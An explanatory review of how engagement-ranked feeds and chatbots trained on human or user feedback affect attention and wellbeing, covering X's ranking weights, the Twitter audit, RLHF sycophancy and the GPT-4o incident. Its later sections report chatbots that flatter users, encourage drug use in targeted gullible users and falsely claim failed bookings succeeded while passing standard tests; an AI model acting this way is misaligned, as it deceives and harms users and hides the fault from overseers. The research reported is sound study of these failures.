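# How Personalised Feeds and AI Chatbots Affect Wellbeing and Attention Over Time

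## What counts as persuasion, attention and wellbeing

Personalised feeds and AI chatbots both adjust to the people who use them. A personalised feed is a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm orders for each user, as on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. The older chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, writes replies in conversation, and some people use one for company as well as information. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study the effects of months or years of use on how people spend their time, how well they concentrate and how they feel.

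Feeds and chatbots belong in one discussion because both learn from people's reactions. Feeds use engagement, which is measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Engagement-based ranking puts the items with the highest predicted engagement first. Chatbots learn during training from human ratings of their answers, which can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People also use both repeatedly, so an influence too weak to notice in one evening can recur hundreds of times in a year. The two differ in that a feed selects from existing items, while a chatbot writes its replies for one person during a conversation.

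Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About a quarter used chatbots daily, including 4% of all adults who did so "almost constantly", and about half did not use them at all. One in ten had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Reported use is higher in the UK. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that two thirds of adults and eight in ten children aged 11 to 17 used chatbots. The figure for children includes occasional users, since it counts anyone who had used a chatbot at least once in six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives daily use as 35% of the children who use them.

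Feeds take up more of the day. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that people in the US and UK average 1 hour 46 minutes a day on social media and another 1 hour 35 minutes on YouTube, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Those totals include time when the television is also on, and not all social media time is spent on ranked feeds. The totals are also uncertain. Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026* (2026) reports that people in the UK watched YouTube at home for 41 minutes a day in 2025, less than half of Ampere's figure. The two estimates cover different populations and places, which may explain some of the gap.

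### Reasons, manipulation and nudges

Critics of these systems often say that they "manipulate" users, and defenders reply that every advertisement and every friend tries to influence someone, so both sides need narrower terms. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, defines such terms for AI-generated text. It defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could at least in theory resist, which distinguishes it from coercion. An output is rational persuasion if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information,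 in ways that tend to degrade the person's decision-making.

El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach, who persuades with reasons when explaining the proven health benefits of exercise but manipulates when shaming the client's body. The same coach may well do both within an hour, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

On an account common among philosophers, manipulators intend to exploit a weakness and hide what they are doing. El-Sayed and colleagues leave out both conditions and consider only what the text is likely to do and by what route. Their definition suits software because people can ask whether a chatbot's replies manipulate without first settling whether it intends anything.

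The definition also doesn't cover whether the person ends up better off. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish "process harm", the damage manipulation does to someone's ability to decide for themselves, from "outcome harm", which follows from the decision. An AI system might use accurate facts to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and that person might then develop an eating disorder, which is outcome harm without process harm. A flattering lie might also get someone to see a doctor in time, which is process harm with a good outcome. Manipulation by a chatbot and unhappiness among its users therefore each need their own evidence.

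Much of what a feed does involves no argument. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video without giving a reason to watch it. Such features are better described as nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that steer behaviour without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in 2008. In their stock example, a cafeteria puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The cake is still available at the same price, but more customers can be expected to take the fruit.

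The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating from data. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps, both of which steer drivers without compelling them. The hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances. If a driver ignores a turn that Google Maps suggests, the app uses the car's new position and live traffic data to suggest a new route. A hypernudge is in effect a long series of nudges, each based on the response to the last. A ranking feed fits this description closely. When a user swipes past two cookery videos and lingers on a third about knives, the feed reorders everything below.

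Yeung considers such techniques "extremely powerful and potent", partly because one change at a company like Facebook can reach millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump slows only a car or two at a time. This argument, based on how the systems work, is a good reason to look for large effects, but experiments are needed to measure the effect on any one person.

Nudges are only sometimes manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues note that any conversation has to present information in some order, and that patients may see a treatment differently if a doctor quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate, though the data are the same. They count such framing as manipulative when it exploits a bias to hide the most relevant facts or distract from them. Google Maps users have a further safeguard because they enter the destination themselves.

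### Two senses of attention

*Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy* (Williams, 2017) is an Oxford doctoral thesis by someone who had spent over ten years at Google. It opens with a faulty satnav that stops a few blocks from the right address on the second trip and miles away on the third. Any sensible owner would return it to the shop, but Williams argues that people put up with the same fault in the technologies that direct their thoughts. The thesis builds on Herbert Simon's observation in the 1970s that attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. Companies then compete for that attention.

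"Attention" has two meanings in this debate. The first is how people spend their time. Researchers measure this in minutes, preferably from phone logs, because people are poor at estimating their own screen time. The second is the ability to concentrate, which includes staying on a dull task, ignoring an interruption or returning to a page after one. Researchers measure this with questionnaires or laboratory tasks. In one well-known task, participants press a key for every digit that appears on a screen except 3, and pressing the key for a 3 indicates a lapse in attention.

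The time people spend on an app doesn't always reflect how well they can concentrate. Someone may watch videos for three hours every night and still read contracts all day without trouble, while another person may use an app for only twenty minutes, spread over forty glances, and get little else done. Williams argues that persuasive technologies distract people from what they want to do in the short term, and may undermine their capacity for reflection and self-regulation in the longer term. The first claim is about how people use their time and is fairly easy to check, but counting minutes can't establish the second, which is about a lasting change in ability.

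Time spent on an app does not show what people want. Ruby Thelot, who teaches design and media studies at New York University, has argued that customers are satisfied, because social media has more users and they are spending more time on Instagram. But *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time* (Heer, 2026) cites a Pew survey from May and June in which just over half of US adults said they spent too much time on their smartphone. Among smartphone owners aged 18 to 29, it was 70%. These answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked rather than what they click on. Heer is wary of such polls, because people may simply have learned to disapprove of their own phone use. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a person can want to watch each next video and still regret the time spent afterwards.

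### Four measures of wellbeing

Wellbeing is not one quantity, and studies of feeds and chatbots mostly measure one or more of the following:

| Measure | What it captures | A usual way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How someone feels right now | Short questions on the phone, several times a day |
| Life satisfaction | A judgement of life as a whole | A rating, often on a ladder from 0 to 10 |
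| Loneliness | The gap between the company a person has and the company they want | A scale with items such as how often one feels left out |
| Symptoms of poor mental health | Signs of depression or anxiety | A screening questionnaire |

The PHQ-9, a common screening questionnaire for depression, covers nine symptoms over the past two weeks, such as poor sleep or little interest in doing things. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 27. A high score is a reason to see a clinician, but it is not a diagnosis. A small shift in a group's average score does not mean that anyone has become ill or recovered.

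Any of these measures can change while the others stay the same. A chat with a friendly bot may lift someone's mood for an hour without giving them any more friends. A student who gives up Instagram may feel calmer in the evenings but lonelier, because they miss the invitations shared there. Life satisfaction tends to change slowly, since it depends on work, money, health and family, which a month without an app doesn't change much. When a service is reported to "harm wellbeing", it is worth checking which measure changed and how long after use the researchers took it.

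People's own judgements of how chatbots affect them are also evidence, but weaker. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, respondents most often said that chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or relationships. They may be right, but they can't report how they would have felt in a year without chatbots, and they would be most likely to miss a slow change.

### How to read the studies

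If a survey finds that people who talk to a chatbot for two hours a day are lonelier than people who hardly use one, the chatbot may have displaced their friends, they may have been lonely already and gone looking for company, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may have caused both. Researchers have great difficulty telling these explanations apart in an observational study, where they record what people do without assigning it. Feeds raise the same problem, since a person who feels low may scroll more because scrolling takes little effort. Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because researchers can check whether use rose before mood fell, but mood often starts to fall before any questionnaire picks it up.

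A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users give up a service for a few weeks, and researchers compare them with users who kept it. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in loneliness, income and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the assignment. Such trials also have weaknesses. Participants know that they have quit and may expect to feel better. Their friends are still on the app, so researchers learn little about what would happen if a whole school left together. Most trials last only a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about effects over years.

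Because studies use different scales, researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people:

effect size = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

If life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 ladder has an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points. Assuming a normal distribution, that would move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. An average effect of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that one person in ten changed by a full SD and the other nine not at all, and these two cases call for very different responses.

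The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people received it. For example, suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to quit an app. If 600 quit and gain 0.2 SD each, while the other 400 keep using it and gain nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.12 SD. Comparing only the 600 with the control group would bring back the selection bias that randomisation removed, because the people who quit may be those with the most self-control or the fewest friends online. Policymakers also often want the intent-to-treat effect, because some people will ignore a real policy too.

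Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can do more damage. If quitting an app makes 50 people happier by one point and another 50 unhappier by one point, the true average effect is zero. But if 20 of the unhappier people drop out before the last questionnaire, the remaining 80 show an average gain of a quarter of a point, purely because of who left. Researchers can check how many people dropped out of each group and whether they differed from the others at the start, but not how they felt at the end.

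## How a ranking feed learns what holds a person's attention

Each time someone opens a ranking feed, software picks a few dozen posts from a vast supply. It first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate, a formula turns the predictions into a score, and the app shows the posts that score highest. The app logs what the user does next, and engineers retrain the model on those logs, so the user's behaviour affects later predictions.

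The formula is simple:

score = sum, over all reactions, of (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction)

The model produces the probabilities, which differ for every user and post. People at the company decide which reactions count, and how much, by setting the weights.

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In documentation from early 2026, X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, which matches the formula above. That release drew complaints, including from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who called the code "redacted". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the weights it was actually using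 on 13 August, and that copying a link counts for 40 times as much as a like.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough whose author read the August code with the help of AI, follows one request from start to finish. X gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps the 50 best and shows 35. For each candidate, the model predicts about sixty things the user might do, from liking the post to blocking its author. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, each second of viewing 0.004 and a report −234.

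The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what other people have already done, so that last number doesn't mean that one report cancels out 468 likes, as is popularly claimed. If the model puts the chance that a particular user will report a post at one in a thousand, the post loses 0.234 points in that user's feed, about what a 47% chance of a like would add. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have no visible effect.

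X also multiplies the total score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and lowers it for the second and later posts by the same author so that one busy account can't fill the screen.

The weights may already be out of date. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk, who owns X, had announced that the feed would no longer rely primarily on likes, reposts and replies. The general design has lasted longer, as the code Twitter published in 2023 also used a formula based on predicted probabilities, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

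### Two posts compared

Suppose a company gives replies a weight of 10, and likes and long watches a weight of 1 each. One user has two candidates, an angry post about politics and a friend's holiday video. With invented probabilities for a reply, a like and a long watch, the scores are:

angry post: 10 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.30 = 1.15

friend's post: 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.57

The user is more than twice as likely to like the friend's video, but the angry post scores twice as high and appears first. Replies account for 0.80 of the angry post's 1.15 points, even though the predicted chance of a reply is only 8%. The formula also counts furious and kind replies equally.

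The friend's video would rank first only if the reply weight were below one third, since with a weight of w the angry post scores 0.35 + 0.08w and the friend's video scores 0.37 + 0.02w. The angry post can rank first without anyone at the company wanting angry posts. They may have chosen a weight of 10 because replies looked like conversation.

Something similar seems to have happened at X. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that in the August code, the weight for an original post is 20 instead of 5 when the user and the author follow each other. The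 same fourfold increase in the invented example would lift the friend's video from 0.57 to 1.17, just ahead of the angry post. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but this is an insider's estimate, not a published measurement.

### When more engagement means less benefit

Engagement can be a poor guide to what benefits people, because they sometimes do things that they would not endorse on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses this problem, starting with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest has eaten nearly all of the chips, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move it out of reach.

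Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims to maximise benefit to users and does not pursue advertising revenue, but it can observe only what users do.

Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

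- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. After that the user would rather leave, but stays for as long as each item happens to catch the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. The totals are:

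average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Moreishness makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, which are again invented numbers:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
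| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the longest sessions occur exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. A company in this position would see its figures improve steadily until some of its heaviest users suddenly deleted their accounts.

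Suppose the company makes its content better instead. Moreishness stays at zero, and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because people stay interested for longer. Sessions again reach 10 items, but the benefit is now 10. An A/B test (a randomised experiment comparing two versions of a product) that measured only session length would show the same result for this change as for the harmful one.

Most real changes probably do a bit of both, since a funnier video is worth more and is also harder to stop watching. If v rises with p in the example, so that v = 2 + p, the benefit rises to a peak of about 6.5, when sessions last just over 6 items, then falls to zero at about 14.5 items. A company could therefore help its users by pursuing engagement up to a point and harm them by continuing past it, and session lengths would not show where that point was.

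Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short clip that answers their question, but may be worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

The model treats only the preferences people hold on reflection as their real ones. Not everyone will accept this, since an evening of silly videos may be worth having even if the viewer wouldn't defend it the next morning. The model also assumes that people can judge, on average, what an app gives them, and that using the app doesn't change their tastes. It can't show how much of a real feed consists of posts that people find hard to resist but don't value on reflection. To find that out, researchers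 have to ask people about the posts they see.

### An audit of Twitter's algorithm

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US adults who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's algorithmic feed and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the first ten tweets in the participant's chronological feed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They could take part up to four times, and the final data cover 1,730 pairs of feeds.

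For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they said how far it leaned left or right, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side.

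Because each participant rated both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. Comparing against the chronological feed also accounts for whom people had chosen to follow, which many earlier studies did not do. The table shows the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations. A plus sign means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
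|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger showed the largest difference. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Milli and colleagues also give percentages, which make the differences look smaller. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones.

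Readers felt slightly happier with the algorithm's picks, by 0.12 SD, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings for whatever brings people back. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 11% of those in the chronological feed, and readers came away thinking worse of that side.

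Participants' wishes fit the model of Kleinberg and colleagues fairly well. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Yet participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only very slightly more overall, and its political tweets less. The audit doesn't show that impulse was the reason, because the researchers compared whole feeds and didn't vary what the algorithm was trained to predict.

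The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and people don't usually rate tweets one at a time as they read. A greater limitation is that the ratings capture reactions moments after reading. They are good evidence of what the algorithm selected and how those tweets made people feel, but they don't show whether a year of such tweets leaves anyone angrier or less happy. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and users learn to write what it rewards. The audit may therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

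Evidence on lasting political effects is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, who found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties after up to three months. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment on nearly 5,000 X users by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. The article reports that switching it on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed.

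### Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build an alternative feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a participant had rated as 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, the tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' feelings differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

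Choosing tweets by what readers said they wanted reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed became less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those they formed with Twitter's selection. Giving people what they ask for may produce a calmer feed in which they rarely see views they disagree with.

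A small change to the rule avoided much of this. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, they cut hostile content sharply without showing people more from their own side. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might contain civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read. But few people fill in surveys, so a platform would have to predict most users' answers, which makes ranking by those answers harder in practice than in this test.

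### What engagement gets right

Engagement does carry information about what people value. Users produce it constantly and at no extra cost, which is one reason Milli and colleagues want companies to combine it with stated preferences rather than discard it. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. If someone says in a survey that they want more foreign news but never opens any, the survey answer may be the less reliable evidence.

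Some reactions are also better evidence of a person's values than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 US users of X in autumn 2024. They asked participants about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own moderately well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the reaction and the user's party. For replies, which people often use to object to a post, the correlation was slightly negative among Democrats (−0.07) and slightly positive among Republicans (0.06).

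Overall, the posts that X's algorithm promoted conflicted somewhat with users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. Only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded were replies, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. This explanation is plausible, and Bier's account of ragebait supports it. However, the data on individual reactions come from just 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the mechanism by changing the weight. If the explanation is right, a company could keep ranking by engagement and still improve its feed considerably by relying more on likes and reposts.

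Dwell time, the seconds a user spends looking at a post, raises a similar problem. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that ranking by such passive signals promotes material that people "can't help rubbernecking", as drivers do at a crash. X's August formula counts viewing time, but at only 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

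What people enjoy can also differ from what they later think was good for them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual wants and enjoyed them more, so their clicks did reflect pleasure. But they felt their time was better spent with the items that matched their ideals, and they were more willing to pay for and reuse a service that recommended those items.

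## How a chatbot learns to please its user

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, training it on people's reactions can change its wording, its tone and sometimes the facts it gives. To build a chatbot, developers usually train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally adjust it using ratings of the answers it writes.

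### From ratings to a reward model

The ratings stage, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
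3. The chatbot writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. A penalty for straying too far from the original model limits the change.

A widely used formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. Raters never see most of the answers the chatbot writes in step 3, so the training relies on a prediction of what they would like. If raters tend to prefer flattering answers, those answers will tend to get higher scores.

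### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what an idealised version of this training does to a chatbot's answers:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the training. A larger β pushes the chatbot harder towards high scores and further from the original model.

Suppose a user is preparing a school talk and believes, wrongly, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The chatbot can go along with this or correct it, and before the ratings stage it does each half the time. Raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The formula then gives:

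| Strength of training (β) | Chance that the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At a training strength of 1, the chatbot agrees as often as raters preferred agreement. With stronger training it agrees far more often, because the algorithm keeps moving towards the higher-scoring answer, even when the scores are close. The same process can make a chatbot more honest. If raters had chosen the agreeable answer only 45% of the time, a training strength of 10 would cut agreement to 12%.

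The result also depends on how often the chatbot went along with the mistake to begin with. A chatbot that started at 1% would reach only 7% at a strength of 10. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when a model is very likely to give the correct answer whatever the user believes.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. To measure how often this bias affects reward models' scores, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers also tried generating several answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring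 one. As they generated more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After the second stage, when the models had been trained on example answers but not on ratings, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

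These models are much smaller than commercial chatbots and learned from fixed datasets, so the result may not hold when a company trains on its users' live reactions. But it fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which ratings can make a chatbot either more or less inclined to please its user. The result also makes developers more responsible, since they choose the example answers.

### Training on users' own reactions

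Paid raters usually follow written guidelines, whereas users react however they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on the hearts that users can add to a reply. Users added hearts to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the reward model's score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, much as engineers weight likes against replies in a feed. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

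In a live test, the version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Its replies were more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot even said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by about 10%, helpfulness fell by 4%, and the researchers saw no such repetition.

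A similar signal contributed to a public failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

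The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't quantify how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the problem. In its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

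OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because a small group of users had liked it in an A/B test. That test was poorly suited to finding this fault, because a sycophantic model is good at winning users' approval.

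Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to a trial phase and explain the known limitations of each update.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue more broadly in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that ratings given in the moment reflect relief, speed and comfort but not harms that build up over months, such as fading skills. A student who gets a finished essay may well give it a thumbs-up, but the rating doesn't show what the student failed to learn. Only trials can show whether sycophancy harms people over weeks.

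### Pleasing some users at their own expense

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a chatbot's behaviour changes when it is trained to get a thumbs-up from users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and had other language models play the users and rate the replies. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

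The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on it. It encouraged their harmful plans but still gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

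Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful often helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, but these too date from 2024, and the users were simulated. Simulated users can be misleading. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots. Real users and chatbots also reinforced each other's flattery, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. The experiments by Williams and colleagues therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often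 it happens in practice.

A newer study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), suggests that targeting depends on what the chatbot can find out about each user. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from 2024, with simulated users, and varied from none to half the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the poster was at fault in a dispute.

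Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the people at fault that they were in the right. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation. Asking the chatbot to say if they were wrong barely helped people at fault: the average rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't. The chatbot could still distinguish people at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had become more likely to tell both groups they were in the right.

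When users' goals were visible during training, the chatbot learned to single out some users, as in the earlier study. It sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When other users were at fault, it sided with them less often than it had before training.

Zhang and colleagues also examined six usable chatbots that other groups had trained for empathy. When people at fault had asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. This comparison is weaker evidence because the chatbots also differ from the original models in other ways.

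### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Sycophancy is hard to measure, partly because some tests count ordinary sympathy as a fault. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. In one example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A chatbot fails the sycophancy test if it starts calling the delay deliberate just because the user insists, and it fails the empathy test if it ignores the frustration.

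Each FIGS conversation has five messages from a simulated user and five replies, and a language model judges the result. The researchers found that eight widely used models tended to give in as the user kept pressing. When instructed to put accuracy first, the models overcorrected and became cold and dismissive.

The test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. When they had two versions of a scenario, they kept the one that another model had failed.

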